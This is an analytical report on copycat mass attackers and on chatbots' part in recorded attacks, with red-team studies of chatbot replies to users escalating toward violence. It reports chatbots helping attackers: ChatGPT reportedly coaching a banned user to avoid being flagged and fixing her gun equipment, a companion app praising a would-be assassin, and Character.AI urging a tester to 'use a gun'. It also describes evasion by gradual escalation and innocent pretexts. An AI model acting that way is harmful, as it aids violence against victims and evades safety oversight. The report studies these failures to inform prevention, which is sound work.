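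Attackers in the case studies most often copied the 1999 massacre at Columbine High School in Colorado. *Different Types of Role Model Influence and Fame Seeking Among Mass Killers* (Langman, 2017) covers 32 attackers who acknowledged having a role model or wanting fame. One, from Hillsborough, North Carolina, visited Columbine before his 2006 attack and copied the clothes of the attackers there. Before a 2008 attack in Kauhajoki, Finland, the attacker photographed the school in Jokela where a shooting had taken place the year before, and changed his hair and clothes to look like the shooter.

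Langman concludes that most of these people felt a personal connection to their role models and were not learning methods from them. Some sympathised with a motive that the press had got wrong. Early reports described the Columbine attackers as outcasts taking revenge on athletes, and later attackers who felt bullied saw themselves in that story.

Five of Langman's cases look like short-term contagion. These attackers were 14 or 15, had done little research, and attacked within two months of an incident they had talked about. Rapid imitation may therefore be mostly a problem of early adolescence, although five cases are far too few to establish that.

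Attackers also copy attackers from other countries. De Andrade Melo, Silva and Sánchez Gil (2025) studied copycat shootings around the world and found that, in countries where these shootings are more frequent, local attackers become role models too.

### Killing to become known

Lankford (2016), in *Fame-Seeking Rampage Shooters*, counted an attacker as fame-seeking only if he had explicitly said or written that he wanted fame. These attackers killed and wounded significantly more people than other rampage shooters. They were also younger, with an average age of 20.4 compared with 34.5, according to figures Langman quotes. They have become more common in recent decades and are more common in the United States than elsewhere, though Silva and Lankford (2024), in *The globalization of American mass shootings?*, found many similarities between American and foreign cases.

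A wish for fame may lead someone to kill more people. But police and reporters also investigate the deadliest attacks most thoroughly, so they are more likely to find a statement about fame after them. Lankford searched every suicide note, manifesto and video he could find instead of drawing a random sample. Many shooters leave no such material, so some of the attackers in his comparison group probably wanted fame too.

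Few attackers seek fame, but those who do matter disproportionately if they kill more people than other attackers and inspire others to copy them. Because they want notoriety, threatening to expose them could backfire.

Some attackers treat the number of victims as a score. A man who killed two television journalists in Virginia in 2015 remarked admiringly that the Virginia Tech attacker had killed nearly twice as many people as the Columbine attackers. Five days later, another man wrote on his blog that killing more people seemed to bring more attention. About a month after that, he attacked a college in Oregon.

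### Online groups that celebrate attackers

Someone who wants admirers can find them in a small online group instead of through national press coverage. Researchers call these communities "dark fandoms". CREST distinguishes a fan from a "true" copycat, who admires an earlier attacker, deliberately tries to repeat his methods and shares his beliefs. By that standard, the two people behind a foiled Valentine's Day plot in Halifax, Canada, were true copycats of the Columbine attackers.

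Dark fandoms overlap with the online networks of nihilistic violent extremists. In *You Talkin' to Me?*, Allen (2025) describes the Columbine attackers as "saint-like figures" in that subculture. Allen also cautions that it isn't clear whom the FBI counts as nihilistic violent extremists.

These groups could help to explain the eight-year gap. A sixteen-year-old today was born more than a decade after Columbine, but a group that shares the images and writings can make the attack feel recent. Membership might also encourage violence by offering status to anyone who carries out an attack. Or people who already want to kill may join for company. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to follow members over time and count how many become violent, but most published research starts with people who have already attacked.

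Groups do have one advantage for prevention. A post that praises an attacker reaches other people, and one of them may report it.

### What a chatbot adds

People obsessed with past attacks once had to do a lot of work to study them. The man who attacked Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut in 2012 built a spreadsheet with details of 500 killers. A chatbot without safeguards could produce a similar spreadsheet within minutes, reconstruct any attack listed, answer questions about it, and speak in the attacker's voice.

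The facts themselves provide little uplift, since most are already public. *When severe violence becomes a script* also cites the criminologist Surette, who concludes that copycat crime is more common in instrumental offending, where people can use instructions from the media, than in expressive violence, where motivation is the limiting factor. Together with Langman's finding that most of the attackers he studied wanted a connection, this suggests that the role-play deserves more attention than the reconstruction.

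Unlike a film or a journal, a chatbot adapts to its user. Allen worries that a companion chatbot shaped by a lonely or delusional user could confirm his fantasies. Thousands of people have chatted with imitations of real murderers and school shooters, some of them on the app Character.ai. Allen cites an extremism researcher who says that would-be attackers have built and talked to chatbots based on the Columbine attackers. One attacker in Langman's study said he heard the voices of the Columbine and Virginia Tech killers, and someone in a similar state of mind who used such a chatbot would get actual replies.

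But Allen sees no reason to think that talking to these personas generally leads to violence, and he expects that most users are merely curious. Some of the personas are plainly jokes, such as one he describes in *Could Chatbots Seduce Us into Extremism?* (2025) that had a distorted version of the Christchurch attacker's name and claimed to be a thermal camera from the future. He also notes that Character.ai removed Disney characters after a legal complaint while many personas of real extremists stayed online.

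A chatbot's harder task is to distinguish a user who is studying an attack from one who identifies with the attacker. The subject of the question doesn't reliably show which. At least five school shooters had written about school shootings for their coursework, and two other attackers owned a psychologist's book on why young people commit them, which a teacher or criminology student might also read.

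The user's relationship to the attacker is more informative. Someone studying an attack usually wants to know what happened, why, and how others could have prevented it. Someone who identifies with the attacker looks for similarities to himself, marks the anniversary, defends the killing or wonders how to surpass it. Identification is one of the eight warning behaviours that threat assessors use, and it tends to show over many conversations. It may not show at all if the user asks only factual questions or says he is writing a novel.

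### Keeping attackers' names out of the news

Lankford and a colleague proposed that the press stop publishing the names and faces of mass shooters but keep reporting every other detail, according to The Journalist's Resource. Campaigns such as No Notoriety ask for much the same. Silva told PsyPost that copycats get almost all the information that feeds their obsession from media coverage of famous attackers and from social media.

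There seems to be no good evidence yet that these guidelines have reduced attacks. Fox and colleagues' results suggest that any benefit within weeks would be small. It is more plausible that the guidelines reduce imitation over the long term, but this would take a very long time to measure. If copycats wait eight years on average, many current attackers chose their role models before newsrooms changed their habits. Online groups also still circulate names and pictures that newspapers leave out.

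The guidelines are therefore worth following mostly because readers lose little. They can understand an attack without knowing the attacker's name, and omitting it denies fame-seekers part of what they want.

### OpenAI's limits on past attacks

OpenAI has chosen a much broader restriction. In April, its *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) acknowledged that people discuss violence for many reasons, including news, history and fiction, and described training ChatGPT to recognise the difference. On October 30, the company announced limits that apply regardless of the reason.

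*OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will give less detail about earlier mass attacks and attackers, even where a user could find the same facts on other websites. It will refuse to piece together how an attack happened, including the attacker's weapons and where he got them. It will also avoid detailed comparisons of how much harm different attacks did. The limits apply "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking". Users can still ask how an attack affected victims and communities, and how to recognise warning signs. OpenAI said the changes would begin within a few weeks, along with other measures such as automatically ending some chats about violence.

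The main advantage of applying the same rule to every user is that attackers gain nothing by lying about who they are. A would-be attacker can claim to be a student, and ChatGPT can't check. The rule also doesn't depend on fear of punishment, so it can hinder someone who expects to die.

It will also block a lot of legitimate work. A journalist may want to know how an attacker got a gun despite a court order, and a student may need an accurate account of Columbine to understand how the myths about it arose. Researchers compare death tolls to find out whether waiting periods or armed guards save lives. Most professionals can use official reports and databases instead, and should check them anyway, but students and members of the public may not know where to look.

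Would-be attackers can use those sources too. If the restriction barely hinders researchers because the facts are easy to find, it can't hinder a determined attacker much either. The benefit has to come from removing a tool that feeds an obsession quickly, privately and for as long as the user wants. Removing it could help someone whose interest is still forming, unless the refusal sends him to a fan group where people are happy to answer.

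The press guidelines leave out the attacker's identity but keep the other details, many of which OpenAI's limits also remove. Langman's cases support giving less detail about attackers. They give weaker support for withholding facts about weapons, because most of the attackers he studied were not looking for methods, though some copied them.

The restriction on comparing harm is the easiest to defend, because some fame-seekers treat death tolls as a ranking and few students need a chatbot to rank massacres. The ban on explaining how attackers got their weapons is harder to defend, because voters and lawmakers need that information to judge gun laws. ChatGPT could meet much of that need with statistics on attackers as a group, such as the share who bought their guns legally, because these don't describe a single attack that a reader could imitate.

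OpenAI plans to publish a safety report in early 2027 that covers how well its safeguards work. The company has not listed the measurements it will include (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). To judge the safeguards, outsiders would need to know how often the safeguards block ordinary questions, and whether users who show signs of identifying with an attacker drop the subject or keep trying.

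## Attackers who used chatbots: the recorded cases

The public record links chatbots to only a few attacks. The most fully reported is the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on February 10, 2026. An 18-year-old killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the village's secondary school, and then herself. Eight months earlier, OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account over conversations about gun violence but had not told the police.

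The quality of the evidence varies widely between cases, and judges have made findings in very few. Prosecutors' claims may fail at trial, and civil plaintiffs describe what they hope to prove. If the attacker dies, there is no criminal trial of that person, so the record tends to be weakest for attackers who can't be punished. Public knowledge of Tumbler Ridge comes mainly from untested lawsuits, a few statements by OpenAI and news reports that cite unnamed sources.

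### Tumbler Ridge: the flag and the ban

In June 2025, the future attacker spent several days describing gun violence scenarios to ChatGPT. An automated system flagged her posts and about a dozen employees debated what to do, according to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026). Some safety staff wanted to alert the police. Company leaders decided the case did not meet their threshold of a "credible and imminent" risk of physical harm, Mother Jones reports. OpenAI has confirmed that it considered a referral, decided against it and banned the account, according to CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026).

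People suing OpenAI describe a clearer warning. In one lawsuit, filed on behalf of a 12-year-old, lawyers allege that the system had flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning", according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). British Columbia's government is also suing. It alleges that the review team recommended a referral to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and that the company's leaders refused, according to Weichel's *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (2026). No court has tested these claims. The failure would be understandable if a dozen people had disagreed about an ambiguous case, but much worse if managers had overruled the staff whose job was to assess the danger. The company's internal documents could show which happened.

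OpenAI's staff could read her chats but had no access to other information about her life. The police had dealt with her several times and had apprehended her under British Columbia's Mental Health Act more than once. In 2023, they went to her home after she started a fire while on hallucinogenic mushrooms. They once took guns from the house and later returned them, although she used other guns in the attack. She had also posted disturbing material on social media. The police knew about the guns and her psychiatric crises, and OpenAI knew about the violent scenarios in her chats, but nobody is known to have combined this information before the attack.

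This is the best argument that a referral would have helped. The province argues in its lawsuit that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". That is possible, but nobody can know whether a call would have prevented it. The police had already responded to serious warnings without preventing the attack, and a report in June would have reached them eight months before it, probably without saying when it would happen. The report might still have given them a reason to look for guns or ask for another psychiatric assessment.

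By the time of the June debate, OpenAI already had some reason to take such conversations seriously. In January 2025, it answered press questions about a man who used ChatGPT before blowing up a vehicle in Las Vegas. In late April, it identified an account that it believed belonged to the suspect in a fatal shooting at Florida State University, and passed the information to the police.

After the Tumbler Ridge attack, OpenAI revised its rules for contacting the police. Its vice president of global policy wrote that under the new rules the company would refer the banned account to them "if it were discovered today", according to The Logic, a Canadian business publication. In April, OpenAI's chief executive told the town's residents he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the authorities, Fortune (2026) reports.

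### Tumbler Ridge: the second account

After the ban, the attacker opened a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI has said it discovered only after the shooting. The public knew almost nothing about the account's contents for seven months, until Mother Jones published the first report on the conversations on September 24, 2026. Its reporter, Mark Follman, said he had reviewed "significant portions" of the attacker's chat history and spoken to several people with knowledge of the matter, according to *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026).

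The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026) points out that the magazine did not disclose its sources. OpenAI did not respond to requests for comment, and the RCMP did not say whether the quoted conversations were genuine. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright violations, which OpenAI denies. The quotations are detailed and Follman has covered mass shootings for 14 years, so the account is credible, but nobody has confirmed it publicly.

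According to Follman, OpenAI banned the first account because the user had asked about mass-killing scenarios at a famous real shopping mall. On the second account, she told ChatGPT about the ban. The chatbot explained why the system had flagged her and advised her how to word her requests so that they would "never get flagged again". ChatGPT sometimes refused her requests, but she found ways around the refusals, partly by following its advice. It went on to discuss how an attack in a classroom might unfold and how many people an attacker might hit.

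The two accounts also contained long fantasies about mass killing, talk of becoming notorious, and graphic images of violence and self-harm that she uploaded. Her last exchanges, on the day of the attack, were about the timing of earlier shootings. In November, Mother Jones published more of the conversations, again from unnamed sources. According to *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats 'deeply disturbing'* (Owen, 2026), ChatGPT responded to a photo of homemade gun equipment in September 2025 with "That's super cute", and later helped her with a fault in the equipment.

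If these reports are accurate, the conversations on the second account were the stronger warning. The scenarios she described in June were violent ideation, an early stage of the pathway from grievance to attack. By September, she was making equipment, which is part of the preparation stage. OpenAI's staff had debated the June conversations at length, but there is no sign that anyone at the company read the September ones before the attack.

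Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether its systems flagged the second account. Follman has asked and received no answer. If the systems missed it, OpenAI needs better detection, including of banned users who return. If they flagged it and nobody acted, the company needs better human review.

The ban kept the user off the tool only briefly. It also showed her that the company was watching, and she then learned to write in ways that attracted less attention. A threat assessor with decades of experience told Mother Jones that evading bans is common on digital platforms: "subjects work around an account ban and keep going". In one recent case, someone evaded a ban, used a chatbot to produce threatening material quickly, and sent it to victims from at least ten email accounts.

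It is harder to say how much the chatbot added to her ability to carry out the attack. Much of what it reportedly told her about past shootings is public. Its help with the fault is closer to uplift, because a general article can't diagnose a problem in one person's equipment, but it is unclear whether that equipment played any part in the attack. The chatbot's friendly tone may have mattered more to her than the information did, but chat logs aren't enough to establish this.

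The threat of prison could hardly have deterred someone who killed herself at the end of the attack, but she did want to avoid being flagged. She may only have wanted to keep her account, or she may have worried that someone would stop her. Either way, the risk of being detected before the attack mattered to her.

### Attackers who asked for information

In four attacks in the first half of 2025, the chatbot's clearest role was answering questions. On January 1, a suicidal 37-year-old soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. Only he died. He had asked ChatGPT about explosives and about avoiding surveillance. In notes that police released, he described the explosion as a wake-up call for the country but also mentioned comrades he had lost, so he seems to have had both a political message and a private reason to die. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given him information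 already available on the internet and warned him against illegal activities.

That claim about uplift is reasonable if the information was as easy to find elsewhere. But a person who gets several answers from one source, each fitted to his last question, saves time and may feel more confident. The warnings evidently did not stop the attacker.

In May, a 25-year-old man died when he set off a bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, injuring four other people. He believed that it is wrong to bring people into existence without their consent, which fits his choice of target. Federal investigators wrote in a criminal complaint that records from an AI chat application showed him looking for information about explosives. The complaint accused another man of supplying the bomber with chemicals. That man died in custody a few weeks later, so no trial tested the evidence.

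Three days after the Palm Springs bombing, a teenage boy stabbed three 14-year-old girls at a school in Pirkkala, Finland. All three survived. He had used ChatGPT for nearly four months to prepare, according to court documents that CNN obtained and Mother Jones describes. Finnish authorities said he made hundreds of queries, including some about stabbing, mass killings and how to conceal evidence. Four months is far longer than the two-week minimum in Clymer and colleagues' safety case, although he used a knife and needed no rare knowledge. The number of queries suggests that a company could have noticed a pattern even if each question looked innocent. OpenAI has not commented publicly on the case.

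The shooting at Florida State University in April 2025 killed two people and injured six. Prosecutors released the ChatGPT conversations of the accused, who was 20 at the time, to a local television station. He had asked when the student union would be busiest, what had happened to school shooters in court, and, according to Futurism, how the country would react to a shooting. Less than three minutes before the first shot, he asked how to operate his gun, and ChatGPT gave him instructions.

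That last answer is perhaps the clearest example of practical help in any of these cases. He could have found the same fact in a manual or a video, but perhaps not in three minutes. By then no human reviewer could have intervened, and only an immediate refusal might have delayed him.

His questions about what happens to school shooters in court are relevant to deterrence. He may have been weighing the punishment, in a state that has the death penalty. Or he may have been curious about a future he had already accepted, like the student described earlier who wanted to know what prison was like. He survived and faces trial, so he may still explain what he was thinking.

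### Users who confided in a chatbot

Besides practical questions, the FSU logs contain messages showing that the accused was lonely and suicidal in the months before the attack, according to a later report by Mother Jones. He worried that he was an "incel", short for "involuntary celibate", a label used by men who resent being unable to find a partner. "Women just hate me", he told ChatGPT. He used the same product to talk about his misery and to ask practical questions, and anyone who read only one kind of message would have missed part of the warning.

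In the Windsor Castle case of 2021, the chatbot was mainly a companion. On Christmas Day, a 19-year-old man climbed into the castle grounds with a loaded crossbow and told a protection officer he was there to kill the Queen. The officer arrested him before he reached her. The man wanted revenge for the 1919 massacre at Amritsar, where British-led troops killed hundreds of Indians. In the weeks before, he had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with a chatbot he had created on the app Replika. When he told it he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed.

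This case has the most reliable record, because the man pleaded guilty and a judge heard psychiatric evidence before sentencing him to nine years in October 2023. The judge found that he had been psychotic, but also that he had acted on homicidal thoughts before he became ill. He had already applied for jobs that might have brought him close to the royal family. The companion's replies therefore encouraged an existing plan and may have made him more determined, but they did not give him the idea.

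He also believed that he would be united with the companion after death, so the threat of prison or even death would have meant little to him. Deterrence by denial failed, because Windsor Castle's unusually strong security did not persuade him to stay away, but the guards and walls did keep him from his target.

Plaintiffs allege that chatbots influenced two other users more strongly. In Connecticut in August 2025, a disturbed man killed his 83-year-old mother and himself. He believed she had tried to poison him, and the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT affirmed this delusion and called the supposed poisoning a "betrayal". In March 2026, a family alleged that Google's chatbot Gemini had exploited a Florida man's emotional attachment to it and sent him on imaginary missions. On one mission, according to the lawsuit, he was armed near Miami International Airport and close to committing a mass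 attack. He hurt nobody else but later killed himself, allegedly with the chatbot's encouragement. Google responded that its safeguards generally work well but AI models are not perfect.

If the allegations about Miami are true, a chatbot supplied the wish to attack, a possibility that the safety case for misuse leaves out. The Connecticut allegations are more modest, since the chatbot may only have strengthened a delusion the man already had. No court has made a finding in either case. Plaintiffs select the most damaging passages from a long chat history, so a fair judgment would require the whole record, including any replies in which the chatbot disagreed or suggested getting help.

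The evidence is firmer for a Pittsburgh man who pleaded guilty in March 2026 to stalking and violently threatening 11 women. Court documents describe how he used ChatGPT as a "therapist" and "best friend" to justify his thinking. He is not known to have carried out the violence he threatened, but the threats were crimes, so the police could arrest him without waiting for an attack.

### The same fantasies with different outcomes

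In Acton, Massachusetts, prosecutors accuse a teenager of murdering his mother and younger brother in August 2026. They say he had asked ChatGPT for "theoretical ideas or fantasy stories" about the killing of his family, according to *Teen charged with murder of mother and brother used ChatGPT* (Tsui and Riess, 2026). A not guilty plea has been entered, and no jury has heard the evidence.

A teenager in Texas spent hours-long sessions asking ChatGPT for scenarios in which he entered his school and shot teachers and classmates, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation that Mother Jones describes. OpenAI's leaders discussed his case and chose not to contact the authorities. The company knows of no violence he has committed since.

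The Texas and Tumbler Ridge users both described shootings at length, and in both cases OpenAI debated a referral and decided against it. The Tumbler Ridge user later killed eight people, while the Texas user, as far as anyone knows, has hurt nobody. He may never have intended to act, or he may have changed his mind, perhaps because someone in his life noticed. The Tumbler Ridge decision looks obviously wrong because of the killings, but the Texas decision might look just as wrong if that user had attacked his school.

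That does not make the Texas decision right, because a teenager who plans a shooting at his own school in detail deserves attention even if he has only a small chance of carrying it out. But the outcome in his case shows why a reviewer's skill should not be judged by a single disaster.

Threat assessors told Mother Jones that they had stopped several other people before any violence occurred. These people's delusions and violent plans had grown with a chatbot's advice and flattery. The assessors did not give names, places or the type of intervention, so outsiders can't check how close any of these people came to an attack. They said chatbots besides ChatGPT were involved, so ChatGPT may be prominent in the public cases because many people use it.

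### The cases side by side

The table covers the eight attacks, including the one at Windsor Castle that failed. The type of evidence stands under each place.

| Attack | Apparent motive | What the chatbot was for | Signs in the chat | What the company did | Could a threat of punishment have mattered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windsor Castle, 2021 (court findings) | Revenge for a massacre, mixed with psychosis | Companionship, encouragement | He called himself an assassin | Nothing known | Probably not |
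| Las Vegas, January 2025 (police and company statements) | Political message, wish to die | Information | Questions about explosives and surveillance | Commented afterwards | No, but he wanted to avoid surveillance |
| FSU, April 2025 (prosecutors' records) | Unclear; lonely, suicidal, felt rejected by women | Information, confiding | Suicidal thoughts, interest in school shooters | Gave the police the account afterwards | Possibly; he asked about shooters' legal fates |
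| Palm Springs, May 2025 (criminal complaint) | Belief that people should not be born | Information | Questions about explosives | Unknown | Probably not |
| Pirkkala, May 2025 (court documents, through the press) | Unclear | Information | Hundreds of questions over four months | No public comment | Possibly; he looked into hiding evidence |
| Connecticut, August 2025 (lawsuit) | Delusion about his mother | Companionship, alleged encouragement | Belief that she had poisoned him | Nothing known before the deaths | Probably not |
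| Tumbler Ridge, February 2026 (company statements, lawsuits, press) | Unclear; talk of notoriety | Information, violent scenarios, alleged encouragement | Scenarios, then homemade equipment | Banned one account; told the police after the attack | No, but she wanted to avoid detection |
| Acton, August 2026 (prosecutors' allegations) | Unknown | Violent stories | Stories about killing his family | Unknown | Unknown |

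Four of the eight attackers died and so could not be punished, a share close to that in the larger counts of mass attacks given earlier. None of the eight is known to have wanted money. Three had a political or philosophical message, which makes them partly strategic by the strict definition, but two of them died and the third expected to be with his companion after death.

Several of them were nevertheless careful. The Las Vegas attacker asked about surveillance, the Pirkkala attacker about concealing evidence, and the Tumbler Ridge attacker reportedly about how to avoid being flagged again. Gill found similar behaviour among lone-actor terrorists, many of whom became more security-conscious as they planned. The Pirkkala attacker may have been worried about punishment after the attack. The Las Vegas and Tumbler Ridge attackers killed themselves, so they were probably more concerned about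 being stopped.

The attacks killed 13 people besides the attackers, if the Massachusetts prosecutors are right about the two deaths in Acton. Even combined, these deaths are far below the threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, but the company's ordinary rules on violent use applied in Tumbler Ridge and led to the ban.

Tumbler Ridge is also the only one of the eight cases in which the company is known to have noticed the user before the attack. Companies rarely publish this information, so they may have flagged users in some of the others. Knowing which users were flagged would help in deciding what to fix, because better detection would not help in a case that reviewers had already read and dismissed.

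The balance between information and companionship in the table may be misleading. Police look for evidence of planning, so they tend to find and publish practical questions. A family suing a chatbot company has to argue that the product influenced someone, so its lawyers look for encouragement from the chatbot. Police and lawyers might describe the same chat history very differently, as the FSU logs suggest.

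### Would they have attacked anyway?

The table includes only attacks that happened or nearly happened. Someone who lost interest after a chatbot refused to help, or whom a chatbot talked out of an attack, would usually leave no public trace. Such a list can therefore contain many failures of safeguards and almost no successes, whatever the true proportion.

An attacker's chat history is also weak evidence that a chatbot influenced the attack, because so many people have one. Schildkraut and colleagues counted 20 public mass shootings in the United States in 2025. Suppose 40% of people like the attackers used chatbots (an invented figure). Then about eight of the 20 would have left a chat history even if chatbots had no effect on violence. Some of those histories would contain questions about the attack, because people look up what they intend to do, as earlier attackers did with search engines.

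Some practitioners think chatbots do more than replace a search engine. The Vancouver threat assessor quoted earlier on "facilitated fixation" told Mother Jones that vulnerable people can now create an action plan they "otherwise would have been incapable of assembling themselves". Her judgment deserves some weight because she works with such people. But the attackers in the FBI's study of 2000 to 2013 all planned without a modern chatbot, and most of the plans in the table were simple. Stabbing classmates or shooting people with an available gun takes little expertise. The claim is more plausible for the two bombings, where technical mistakes are more likely, but nobody has shown in either case that the attacker depended on the chatbot.

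Another practitioner cautioned that single cases don't prove that the technology alone causes violence, because attackers usually have several motives and influences. The Tumbler Ridge attacker had a history of suicidal thoughts, hospitalisation and violent online content before OpenAI flagged her account. The Windsor attacker had the idea for his attack before he started using his chatbot companion. In both cases, the chatbot could have strengthened the intention or sped up the plan, but the available evidence can't show whether it did.

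Complete chat logs would let researchers see whether an attacker's plans changed after a particular reply, whether he acted on the information, and what he did when the chatbot refused. If he went straight to another source and found the answer there, the chatbot's help would have made little difference. If he dropped that part of the plan for good, the refusal probably worked. Researchers would also need the logs of people who had similar conversations but never attacked anyone, such as the teenager in Texas. AI companies hold most of these logs, and few outsiders have seen any of them.

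## How chatbots answer users who move toward violence

Few outsiders can read attackers' chat logs, so most researchers instead pose as users moving toward violence and grade the chatbots' replies.

A chatbot can help a user who is moving toward violence by giving him practical information or by encouraging him. It can encourage him by agreeing that his grievance is justified, praising his plan or treating violence as the natural next step. In the Florida State University case, a chatbot gave gun instructions. In the Windsor case, a companion chatbot told a would-be assassin that it was impressed. Encouragement may matter more for someone who already has a knife and a target, because he lacks little except resolve.

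### How encouragement builds up

A filter can often detect a request for dangerous information because the user usually has to name what they want, but when a chatbot encourages violence, the user often hasn't asked it to. For example, a man might tell a chatbot that his manager humiliated him, and it responds with sympathy. The next day he says that his colleagues laughed, and it agrees that they were cruel. Two weeks later he says that some people only learn when they suffer, and it replies that his anger makes sense. A filter that checks messages one at a time would be unlikely to block any of these.

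Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and flatter its user, makes such conversations more likely. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their replies, and people tend to like agreement. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) cites a study in which 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human respondents did, including when users described deceiving or manipulating others. OpenAI once withdrew a version of its GPT-4o model over concerns that it was too agreeable and reinforced harmful beliefs, according to *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan, 2026).

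Role-play adds to the problem because a chatbot playing a character can produce lines it would otherwise refuse to write. The model may also keep treating the exchange as fiction after the user has stopped doing so. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) examined the reasoning a large Qwen model wrote before replying to delusional users, and found that the model frequently justified its replies as creative writing, metaphor or role-play. In one case, the model wrote that it should not claim to be sentient "in a scientific sense" but was alive within the story.

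The length of a conversation also affects how a chatbot answers. A language model writes each reply by continuing the whole conversation so far. If it has already agreed with the user 50 times, those replies are part of the text it continues, and the developer's instructions make up a shrinking share of that text.

### Requests for practical help

In March 2026, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, and CNN published the best-known test of whether chatbots give practical help to users who move toward violence. Testers posed as distressed users who gradually escalated toward violence, according to Android Authority. The scenarios included school shootings, bombings and assassinations. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reports that the testers posed as 13-year-olds on two accounts and collected 720 responses across 18 scenarios, or about 72 from each of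 ten chatbots.

Eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses, according to ASIS, an association of security professionals. Perplexity helped every time and Meta AI 97% of the time. Only Snapchat's My AI and Anthropic's Claude refused more often than not, and only Claude consistently discouraged the user, in 76% of responses. In one refusal quoted by Gizmodo, Claude cited "the clear pattern of your questions". The user had moved from revenge on bullies to a particular school and then to buying a knife, a question that might have looked harmless on its own.

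Encouragement was much rarer. Character.AI actively encouraged violence in seven cases, roughly a tenth of its responses. In one, it told the tester to "use a gun" on a health insurance executive, though the tester hadn't asked for a method. DeepSeek ended its advice on choosing a rifle with "Happy (and safe) shooting!", which treats the user's plan as normal, though it doesn't help him carry it out.

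Gizmodo cautioned that the test was limited in scope and statistical rigour. It is also hard to tell from the headline rates how useful the help was. A map of a school campus counts as assistance, but anyone can find one, so a chatbot that provides it adds little to a user's ability to carry out an attack. Providing the map is still alarming when the user has just talked about revenge.

The Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark tried to measure uplift directly. Tech Against Terrorism (2026), an organisation that works against terrorists' use of the internet, launched it at the United Nations in July. The pilot graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, each to a single question with no follow-up. The testers also ran equivalent web searches, and about a third of the responses gave real help beyond what a competent person would have found that way.

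The models refused outright in 57% of cases. In another 15%, they warned the user that the request was dangerous but then answered it, so anyone checking only for warnings would have counted these responses as successes. The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but answered roughly two-thirds of those in some less obvious categories of attack planning.

The models complied with 17% of requests when the user declared a harmful purpose and 42% when he gave an innocent one, although the technical content was the same. An attacker who hides his purpose may therefore get more help than a test user who announces it. This supports OpenAI's decision in October to limit answers about past attacks whatever reason the user gives.

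The benchmark's overall rate does not measure how likely a typical chatbot user is to get help with an attack. Of the 27 models, 23 were open-weight, so anyone can download and run them, and some were small models that few people use as everyday assistants. Third parties had removed the safety training from two of the models, which complied with 89% and 100% of requests. The pilot also covered only 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse on its list.

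A chatbot's refusal to answer a single question is weak evidence that it would also refuse a persistent user. Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026) reports that US government investigators needed less than half a day to get detailed attack plans from popular chatbots.

### Agreement and encouragement

Dukić and colleagues at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism, examined how chatbots respond to a user's beliefs rather than to requests for methods. The UK AI Security Institute supported the study. Two analysts each held ten-turn conversations with ten chatbots about antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants, posing as users who were curious about extremist ideas, already believed them, or wanted to act on them. This produced 180 conversations and 1,800 replies, which they scored from 1 (no risk) to 5 (critical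 risk).

The choice of chatbot affected the score far more than the topic or the user's apparent extremism did. Arya, a chatbot from the fringe social network Gab, averaged 4.2 and produced 162 of the 216 replies that scored 4 or more. The finding also holds without Arya. The nine mainstream chatbots averaged from 1.1 for Claude to 2.2 for the companion apps Replika and Nomi, while their combined average was 1.6 or 1.7 on each of the three topics.

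Every conversation involved hateful or conspiratorial ideas, so the study can't show how much prompts matter in general. It does suggest that developers have a good deal of control over the risk. But the mainstream chatbots were no more careful with users who wanted to act (an average of 1.7) than with those who were merely curious (1.8).

None of the chatbots encouraged violence, and even Arya argued for legal means, but several replies to users who wanted to act did not challenge violence. About a fifth of the mainstream chatbots' replies, and nearly half of Nomi's, agreed uncritically with the user. The most common harm in the high-risk replies was support for a conspiracy theory, which can give someone with a private grievance a group to blame.

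About one mainstream reply in 30 was high-risk. That sounds low, but people in long conversations receive many replies. If every reply carried the same independent risk, the chance of at least one high-risk reply in *n* replies would be

1 − (29/30)ⁿ

The formula gives 29% for ten replies and 97% for 100. In practice, high-risk replies cluster in certain chatbots and conversations, so fewer users would receive one than the formula implies, but those who did would tend to receive several.

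Dukić and colleagues' results appear to conflict with the seven cases in which Character.AI encouraged violence, but the tests differed. CCDH's scenarios included attacks on named people, while the ISD analysts mostly expressed hostility toward groups. Character.AI's replies also depend on the personality a user chooses, and the ISD analysts set theirs up as an honest, loyal friend.

Actors can only guess how a person in crisis would write. The best evidence from real conversations comes from *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 391,562 messages from 19 users who reported psychological harm from chatbots and whose logs showed signs of delusion. Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o. An AI model classified the messages and marked 133 user messages as expressing violent thoughts about others. Two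 researchers confirmed 82 of them.

The chatbots discouraged violence in only 16.7% of these cases. The paper gives conflicting figures for how often they encouraged it, with 33.3% in the introduction and a chart but 17% in the main text of the results. The 17% may be an error, since it nearly matches the rate of discouragement. On either figure, the chatbots encouraged violent thoughts at least about as often as they discouraged them.

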